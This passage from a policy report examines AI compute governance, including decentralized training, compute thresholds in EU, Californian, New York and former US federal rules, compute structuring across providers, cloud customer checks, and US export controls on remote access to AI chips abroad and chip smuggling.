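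Even small organizations do better with conventional clusters. Marin, an open-source project that has grown to ten full-time employees, began training a new model in August 2026. It plans to train the model on 18 trillion tokens, with 23 billion parameters active for each token (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

### What governments stand to lose and gain

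Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training, along with cheaper hardware and better algorithms, to help spread advanced capabilities. They think decentralized training would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' parameters stopped doing so. While anyone can download a stronger model than Covenant-72B, a group that wants a capable model has little reason to train one over the internet.

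Their worry about shutting systems down extends to finished models. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't put it beyond control, because running it for many users takes specialized chips that are mostly in data centers. A peer-to-peer network that could also run models would remove that point of intervention. Covenant's developers haven't built such a network. Their training run depended on a validator, and every update passed through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A government could have ordered Cloudflare to close the accounts, although the participants might then have moved to another provider.

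The same methods make compute structuring easier, since the parts of a divided run need to communicate less.

Kryś and colleagues also see benefits, but take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. Owners of private data, such as conversations or records from cars, could train a shared model without handing the data to an AI company. The data could also stay in its own country, which might make international projects easier. Models owned by many people could limit the power of the few companies that now dominate AI. So far, there is less evidence for these benefits than there is that the training works. Covenant-72B, for example, learned mostly from public web text.

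Low-communication training changes where chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful, and suggest extending them to memory performance and the networking equipment inside servers. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that decentralized projects invent.

### Whether it is a policy problem yet

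In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that the danger of decentralized training is overstated. Only around a dozen companies, they say, own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all of each company's sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The article adds that the fiber construction for a secret network of small data centers would expose it.

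The argument from ownership is still strong because it doesn't depend on the size or location of the buildings. The argument about fiber is now weak, since Google's test needed no new cables.

Epoch AI points out that rules enforced only at large data centers can't reach models trained elsewhere, so they can cover only models too large for decentralized projects to train. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that developers could exceed existing compute thresholds using hardware too small to require registration under proposed rules, though at steeply rising cost.

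Much of the disagreement is about which models a government wants to oversee. Internet training poses little threat to rules for the most capable models of the day, because it is far behind and may not catch up. It poses a greater threat to rules meant to keep a fixed level of capability out of general reach, because the compute needed to reach that level is falling and a scattered network will eventually be able to supply it.

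Reinforcement learning could make training across scattered sites practical sooner. The model attempts many problems, and developers adjust it toward the attempts that scored best. Producing the attempts takes most of the chip time, and scattered machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a central cluster makes the adjustments. Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 machines. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

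Training INTELLECT-2 on scattered hardware was more impressive than the model it produced. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to the scattered hardware. Prime Intellect went back to a centralized cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

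## Writing compute thresholds that hold when hardware is spread out

A compute threshold is an amount of computation or hardware above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers can set one for a training run, the cluster at a site, a company, or a customer's use of cloud providers. If a developer divides its hardware among several sites, the training run's total computation stays the same, but each site may fall below a limit that a single large site would have exceeded.

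### What four legal texts count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 27, 2026). The article doesn't mention sites, clusters or networks. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it that is comparably capable or influential.

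California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the law in the AGORA database (*California SB 53*, 2025). A company whose model exceeds the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

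New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now uses the same two numbers, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). The legislature replaced the first version of the law in 2026, so older descriptions are out of date. The first version, described in FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, required more than $100 million in computing costs as well as 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one.

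President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also had a 10²⁶ test for models, but added a test for hardware. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to make companies report any computing cluster that met three conditions, unless the department set others:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter"
- data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them
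- they had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI

Companies had to report the location and capacity of each large cluster, so the government would have had a list of them whether or not anyone was using them to train a model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

The order's cluster test didn't specify a numerical precision or define "a single datacenter". Its limit of 10²⁰ operations per second is the peak of about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision, but about 101,000 at 16-bit precision. Meta's Prometheus has 770,000 H100e in 27 buildings, or about 28,500 per building. As one data center it would be far above the limit, but if each building counted separately, the average building would be well below it.

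### The same chips in one site or twenty

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e and runs them at 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.95 million H100e-days, or just under 20 days using all the chips. At 0.9 kilowatts per H100e, which is typical of today's largest sites, the chips need about 90 megawatts of IT power.

The table shows what happens if the developer divides these chips equally among several sites, each belonging to a different cloud provider, and trains for 20 days. The last column applies a hypothetical rule that each provider must report any customer who uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

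| Sites | IT power per site | Peak per site (operations per second) | FLOP per site | Run test: 10²⁶ in total | 2023 cluster test: 10²⁰ per second | Customer test: 10²⁵ per provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 MW | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | met | met | met |
| 2 | 45 MW | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | met | not met | met |
| 10 | 9 MW | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | met | not met | met |
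| 20 | 4.5 MW | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | met | not met | not met |

The run test is the only one in the table that gives the same result in every row. A revenue test would too, because it doesn't count hardware. The cluster test fails as soon as the developer uses two sites. If the government counted 16-bit operations, 100,000 H100s would fall just short of the limit even in a single building.

The executive order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. By default, a run counted only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met the three conditions. A provider would therefore not have had to report a foreign customer's run that used the two-site arrangement, even though the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

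Deleting the words "physically co-located in a single datacenter" would fix part of the problem. The test would then cover linked sites like Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, whose connections are presumably far faster than 100 gigabits per second. It would still miss low-communication training, which Google has tested over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A drafter could also delete the network condition and count all the chips an organization uses for one model, wherever they are. But that would effectively be a run test, and it would lose the main advantage of a cluster test, that outsiders can check it. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment before any training starts, while the total compute for a run is in the developer's records.

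Splitting a training run across sites can even push it over a run threshold. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group of chips to eight wastes a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. A run that takes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one site would then take about 10²⁶.

### Adding up a run

The European Commission explains how to calculate training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer can use hardware records:

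training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × average utilization

If the number of chips changes during the run, or the run uses several sites, the developer calculates the compute for each period or site separately and adds the results. For many language models, the developer can instead use the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, which requires no information about hardware or sites.

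The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent in estimates of training compute. It counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach the threshold in half the time on the same hardware.

A training run's compute total also has to include work that doesn't look like training, such as generating attempts at problems for reinforcement learning. An overseer who counted only the machines that updated INTELLECT-2's weights would have missed four-fifths of the total. SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly include reinforcement learning. The European guidelines include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, even compute used to generate private training data that the developer later discards.

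However, the guidelines don't count compute used for failed experiments. They also exclude a parent model's training compute from the total for a smaller model distilled from it, even if the same developer trained both.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply to training runs divided among companies than to runs divided among buildings. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an unrelated company continues training it with another 6 × 10²⁵. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ on a model, and on a literal reading neither company qualifies. New York's definition is the same, except that "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". This would cover two companies that planned the division together, and perhaps the participants in a decentralized run, but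 not a company that downloaded someone else's published model and continued training it.

The EU's approach is stricter here because a company that starts from an existing model has to count the compute used to train that model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. In the example, the second company uses as much compute as the first, so it would be responsible for a model with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

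All these rules rely on developers to report truthfully. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. The threat of punishment helps, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

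### Tests based on the company

A revenue test is easy to check from tax returns or audited accounts, and it doesn't depend on where the company keeps its chips. Because SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine affiliates' revenue, a company can't avoid the test by putting each data center in a separate subsidiary. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also makes common ownership easier to trace by requiring a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it.

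But revenue is a poor guide to who can train a large model. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the H100 rental price that Newkirk and colleagues used in their study of power costs, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $112 million. A startup with almost no revenue could pay that with investors' money. In California, it would still have the basic duties of a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. A federal draft bill from June 2026 would add a revenue threshold for the basic category too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

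Spending is a better measure because it includes rented chips. The July 2026 version of another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, combined the 10²⁶ test for models with a test of both revenue and spending. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, a company would have counted as a large developer if, over 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent $1 billion or more on developing AI. A developer that rented chips from ten cloud companies would have had to count its spending at all ten. The sponsor has since revised the bill, and Congress has not passed it.

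Regulators could also add up all the compute a company owns, the approach Heim and Pilz favor. This would quickly identify the few firms with enough hardware for a frontier model, but it would undercount the compute available to companies that mostly rent. The chips in Colossus 1, for example, would count toward SpaceXAI's total and not toward that of its tenant, Anthropic. An owner's total also includes chips busy serving customers. Regulators could reasonably use these totals to decide which companies to question, but not to conclude that a particular training run took place.

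### Compute structuring

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, borrows the idea of structuring from finance. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Structuring is the crime of breaking a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid that report, even if the money came from a legal source. A bank must add together all the cash deposits it knows a customer has made in a day. Banks send their reports to a government agency, which can combine those from different banks.

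Compute structuring means splitting a training run across sites or providers to keep each part below a threshold, much as people split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. If the threshold applies to the whole run, splitting doesn't help the developer avoid it unless they also lie about the total or fail to report it. But if the threshold applies to each site or provider separately, splitting can work without any false statement, so these thresholds need rules for adding up the parts.

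A single cloud provider can add up a customer's use across its own data centers fairly easily, because it holds all the records. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, this gets harder when the customer uses several providers. Kryś and colleagues agree that such splits would be hard to detect unless providers share information. They suggest looking at how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, but warn that a developer could probably disguise the pattern. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so there was little pattern to detect even without disguise.

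*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a technical system that would let providers share information about their customers while protecting privacy. The objections are that training runs are commercially sensitive and that competitors who exchange customer details may violate antitrust law. Reporting to a government agency, as banks do, would avoid direct exchanges. But the agency would then hold a list of who is training what and on how many chips, which would be valuable to spies and open to abuse.

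The paper also suggests setting the threshold so that a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it. In the table, for example, a reporting limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per provider means that ten providers aren't quite enough to hide the 10²⁶ run. Each additional provider requires another contract and adds people who might become suspicious. However, coordinating many small clusters gets easier as low-communication training improves.

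### Customer checks by cloud providers

A provider has to know who its customers are before it can add up each one's compute use, because one developer could open accounts under several names. Know-your-customer rules, which also come from banking, would require providers to verify a customer's identity, its owners and the purpose of its work. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would count the chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. Providers wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code, and they already keep most of the necessary records for billing.

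Executive Order 14110 does not prove that reporting by cloud providers is feasible in practice, although Ansari considers it proof. The order only directed the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers, and it lasted less than 15 months.

Any such rule has to set the period over which providers add up a customer's use. At 30 percent of peak, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 195,000 H100e-days, which could be 10,000 H100e for 20 days or about 530 for a year. A short period lets a developer stay below the limit by training more slowly, while a long one covers many more customers. About 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, enough for at most 1,600 customers at a time to use 10,000 each, or up to 30,000 to use 530 each.

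Many of the reported customers wouldn't be training models. A company that runs a popular chatbot can use as many chip-hours as one that trains a model, and a provider that counts only chip-hours can't tell them apart. The agency receiving the reports would have to ask each customer what it was doing, or ask the provider for more intrusive data.

Customer checks also miss developers that own their chips, as Google and Meta do. A developer could split a run between its own hardware and rented hardware, and the provider would see only the rented part. If the provider is abroad, it may have no duty to report to the developer's government, although export licenses can impose conditions on some foreign customers. Requiring the developer to report the total covers both cases, so customer checks are most useful for catching developers that don't report or that underreport.

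### Lowering the limit for clusters

Governments could also require owners to register much smaller clusters. Rahman recommends combining rules for models with a requirement to register clusters that exceed a limit on either computing speed or memory. Memory matters because in the usual form of low-communication training, each group of chips must hold a full copy of the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that a memory limit for unmonitored clusters might be enough. If not, governments could lower the maximum size of these clusters, though this would make compute tracking harder and more intrusive.

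Lowering the limit quickly increases the number of possible registrants. The 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 could have formed at most about 320 clusters large enough to meet the 2023 American test, but up to 16,000 clusters at a limit of 1,000 H100e. A cluster that small needs less than a megawatt, so satellite analysts would have little chance of finding owners who failed to register. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies, but acknowledges that skilled adversaries might evade the providers.

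Random checks of individual chips would remove the need for a minimum cluster size. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and an inspector examines a random sample of chips. The paper proves that a developer can't lower the chance of detection by spreading a forbidden run over more chips. The run takes the same total chip-time, so it leaves the same expected number of snapshots, and spreading those snapshots over more chips makes a random sample more likely to include one.

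Suppose a run leaves 100 snapshots in a country with 1,000 chips, and the inspector examines 30 of the chips. If the snapshots are on 50 chips, with two on each, the inspector has a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. If they are on 100 chips, the chance is 96 percent. The proof holds only if the inspector can sample from all the chips the developer might use, so unregistered chips would defeat the method.

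## Applying export controls to data centers abroad

Registration works only on owners who are subject to the government that keeps the register. For chips in other countries, the main tool is export control, which requires a license before certain goods leave a country. The American system also requires a license to move those goods between foreign countries or to transfer them to someone else within the same foreign country. The United States has applied export controls to AI chips since 2022, and since November 2026 it has also tried to control who rents them.

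### Who has power over a chip in another country

Suppose a Singaporean company owns 5,000 Nvidia chips in a building in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. Malaysia can send inspectors or cut off the power. Singapore can give orders to the owner, and China to the customer. The United States can do none of this directly, but Nvidia is an American company, so Washington can decide whether the owner gets more chips.

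American export controls cover these chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they may never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology, software or factory equipment. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis of the newest controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that they keep this rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

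| Fact about the chips | What depends on it in American rules |
| --- | --- |
| Technology used to design and make them | whether the controls apply at all |
| Country where they are | whether a shipment there needs a license |
| Owner's headquarters | a license for Chinese companies anywhere, and an exemption for American ones in five countries |
| Customer's headquarters | a license for data centers that supply Chinese companies with a lot of compute |

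The control in the last row is the new one and the hardest to enforce. A chip's country and owner usually stay the same for years, but a data center can change customers in a day without moving any hardware.

### From selling chips to renting them out

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* tightened the rule and extended the controls to many more countries, including the Gulf states, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

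A Chinese company could still rent the chips it couldn't buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

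BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let a foreign data center apply for approval once and, if approved, receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

In its last days, the Biden administration went much further and tried to directly control how AI compute was distributed worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), published in January 2025, combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with a new control on the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced unpublished models. Close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries would each have had a quota through 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s, with room for more at approved data centers. To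 get general approval, an American cloud company would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of close allies.

Those percentages were siting rules that would have applied to companies that own most of the world's AI chips. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how well the percentages would have worked.

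The American government turned to deals with individual governments instead. That same month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build. The Emirates promised to prevent diversion of the chips and to finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as their own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, G42's allowance is roughly 90,000 H100e. That is less than 5 percent of the 2 million H100e that Epoch AI projects for G42's Stargate site by the start of 2028, so the American government could still refuse to authorize the rest.

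Dropping the diffusion rule left exporters unsure whether they needed a license to sell to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. BIS (2026) clarified in guidance dated May 31 that the license requirement was older than the diffusion rule and still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips exporters shipped in the intervening year. The guidance didn't require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

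### The license for data centers with Chinese customers

The rule that followed the guidance on Chinese buyers dealt with Chinese companies that rent computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are for a data center that will give certain companies access to a "significant volume of computing power". These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case. In its announcement, BIS attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

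"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS uses to compare chips:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or around 300 of the newer chips in Abilene, which would fill just over four racks. This much computing power would need about 0.7 megawatts at the 0.9 kilowatts per H100e typical of today's largest sites.

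A limit of 758 H100s is very low compared with earlier limits. The cluster test in the 2023 executive order began at about 50,500 H100s, almost 70 times as many. At 30 percent of peak performance, 758 H100s would take more than eight months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, and seven years to perform 10²⁶. The limit therefore covers any Chinese customer who could train a leading model at one site, as well as a great many who couldn't. Satellite analysts could not identify a facility this small, so enforcement has to rely on sales records, customer checks and informants.

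The rule handles chips spread across several sites better than the 2023 order did. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources and balance workloads over a network as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among linked buildings.

A developer could still stay under the limit by dividing the chips among unrelated operators. At 30 percent of peak, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one year needs about 5,300 H100s, which a developer could rent from eight operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. Low-communication training could let the eight groups of chips work on the same run, with some loss of efficiency. The government might argue that this made the data centers "linked", but each operator would see only its own part. In export law,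 "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator can't just avoid asking questions, but it also can't be expected to guess what seven competitors are doing.

The limit's effect also depends on whose use counts toward it. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to compute for "companies", while Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". If each customer has its own limit, a data center would not need a license to supply ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each.

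The license requirement also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through an intermediary. A data center that buys chips for local customers, even second-hand, needs a license if it later gives Chinese companies more access than is permitted.

BIS exempts recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less dangerous. But the same kinds of chips can recommend videos or train a language model, and a data center operator can't tell from the number of chips a customer rents which one the customer is doing. The exemption therefore gives customers an incentive to describe language model training as recommendation work, and checking that description would require some insight into their computing jobs.

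### What the rule leaves out

The new license controls rented compute only through the movement of hardware. It applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so reports that it covers data centers anywhere in the world are slightly too broad. Shipping a chip from an American warehouse to a data center in Texas doesn't trigger it, so the license doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in the United States. This gap is less alarming than it sounds, because American authorities can inspect the site and demand its records.

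The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would change the underlying statute to let BIS regulate remote access directly. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports this change but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

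The weaker legal basis matters most for chips that are already abroad. Under the rule, data centers that were serving Chinese companies before it came out must get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat will worry an operator that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but not one that has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the government's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, so a court may have to decide how far back the rule applies.

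### Licenses for five more countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with buyers who could not have obtained them legally. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials.

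Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this license as long as someone reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exemption doesn't affect the separate license for data centers with Chinese customers.

| Location and owner | Customer | Country license | Data center license |
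| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johor, American owner | American developer | exempt, with reports | no |
| Johor, American owner | Chinese developer using 5,000 H100e | exempt, with reports | yes |
| Johor, Malaysian owner | Malaysian bank | yes | no |
| Johor, Malaysian owner | Chinese developer using 500 H100e | yes | no |
| Osaka, Japanese owner | Chinese developer using 5,000 H100e | no | yes |

The exemption lets American cloud companies install chips without waiting for approval, which gives them an advantage over local companies. If they gain market share as a result, more of Southeast Asia's compute will belong to the few companies that already own most of the world's AI chips. The US government could then oversee that compute more easily, even if the number and location of the data centers stayed the same. Malaysia would benefit less, because it would have to deal with owners who answer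 to another government.

The rule may also reduce data center construction. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects it to lower demand for AI computing at existing and new data centers in the region, with Malaysia hit hardest (Park, 2026). A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia's government said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips. Such a law could help American enforcement, because local inspectors can enter buildings that BIS can't. Host governments also have a reason to cooperate, since under the rule those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower standing in the export control system.

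### When the rule takes effect

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published in the Federal Register, but news reports gave conflicting dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) wrongly reported that it would take effect in 90 days. Other dates circulated because BIS had announced the rule on November 15 and filed the text for public inspection on November 16.

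Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of compute have a 90-day grace period, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. A conditional 30-day allowance covers shipments that were already on their way.

An interim final rule applies while the public is still commenting on it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and BIS could then change the threshold or the definition of linked data centers.

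### Why companies build abroad, and where

American companies have several reasons to put AI chips in other countries. Some customers want quick responses, and some governments require certain data to stay at home. Grid delays push construction toward places with plentiful power, which in the model by Qu and colleagues include the Arabian Peninsula. Gulf governments can supply money and land as well as electricity, and they don't face the local opposition that has stopped projects in many American towns. For Chinese companies, the main attraction of a foreign data center has been the chips inside it.

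In 2024 the Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wú and Zoe Hawkins made the first map of where the big cloud companies offered AI chips to the public. Their paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, sorted countries by the best chips available there. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training advanced models, "Compute South" countries had older chips more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries had none. The researchers argued that a country with AI compute on its territory is better placed to make rules for AI.

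In a newer count, which The New York Times published in June 2025, the Oxford group found AI data centers in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations used for AI work.

These maps are less useful for finding the largest clusters. They cover only public cloud services, so they miss hardware that companies keep for their own use. The 2024 categories also depend on the type of chip rather than the number, so a country with a few hundred H100s would have counted as part of the North. The distinction between training and inference chips has also become less clear, since companies now use their newest chips for both.

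Hosting data centers also gives a country only limited power over them. Malaysia can close a data center in Johor, but it can't supply replacement chips or compel a foreign customer to explain a training run. The United States has a great deal of influence over future chip shipments but little over the data center itself, so each government could do more with the other's help.

### Hosting by allies or keeping the largest sites at home

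Supporters of building data centers in friendly countries expect continued chip exports to give the United States lasting influence there. A data center needs new hardware every few years to stay competitive, and the American government can withhold it if the host breaks its promises. Small authorizations like those of November 2025 make the threat more credible, because most of the planned hardware has yet to arrive.

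They also worry about who would build the sites if American companies didn't. In *Nigel Cory Testimony*, given to a US congressional commission, Cory (2026) says that Chinese cloud companies are rapidly adding data centers in emerging markets, and that Chinese firms have already built undersea cables, data centers and mobile networks that carry and process a significant share of the world's data traffic. This is a good reason to compete for ordinary cloud customers but a weaker one for exporting gigawatt-scale AI sites, because Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's that China couldn't supply chips for many of them in the next few years, even if the hosts asked it to.

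The main argument for keeping the largest data centers at home is that the exporting country has limited control over chips after delivery. It can withhold new chips, but the old ones can run for years in a building that the host country's police and power company control. A hostile host could seize the site, and foreign spies could get into it even if the host is friendly.

Losing a model to theft may be worse than losing the chips. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, a company has to put a copy of the model's weights there, and a thief who copies them can use them anywhere with suitable hardware. The diffusion rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The November 2026 rule formally removed that control, so the US government now has to protect weights abroad through the conditions it attaches to chips.

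Hosting data centers can also give a country influence over the United States. The 2 million H100e planned for the Emirates roughly equal the compute OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI will presumably have far more by 2028, but losing a site of that size would still hurt the company. The US government might hesitate to punish a host country if doing so would cut off a leading American developer.

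The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of work a data center does. Training can take place far from users, so a company loses little by keeping its most advanced unreleased models in domestic data centers, provided it can get enough power there. Foreign sites are better used to run finished models for customers in the region. The weights could still be stolen, but a model already on sale is usually less valuable to a thief than one competitors haven't seen. A government could make this division a condition of its chip licenses, but enforcing it would require knowing what the chips are used for.

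The United States can let Chinese companies buy advanced chips or rent them in data centers abroad. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible for exporters to win approval to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The United States can't take back a chip once it is in China, whereas a data center in Japan can end a Chinese customer's access within minutes. So if the American government is willing to let a Chinese company have a certain amount of compute, it keeps more control by letting the company rent chips in an allied country than by letting it buy them.

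### Data centers in orbit

A few companies want to put AI chips in space, where solar power is plentiful and there is no need to wait for a grid connection. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit. American law therefore applies to satellites registered in the United States, although inspectors cannot visit them. But under American export regulations, launching something into space is not an export, so the November rule may not apply when a Chinese company rents chips on an American satellite.

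## Checking where chips are

An American export license specifies a destination, but the chips may not stay there. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. Location verification means checking where a chip physically is after those sales.

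### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is probably from Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 466,000 chips for those two years, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a similar figure of 452,000, but in H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate of the number of chips is 378,000. Epoch AI's median in H100 equivalents is about 660,000, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models.

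Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, are fairly close, but they support each other less than they seem to because both estimates use some of the same cases. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent.

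At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute. The rest, which Chinese companies bought legally or made in China, comes to roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The New York Times count of 1.16 million for Chinese companies is so close to this that it probably leaves out smuggled chips.

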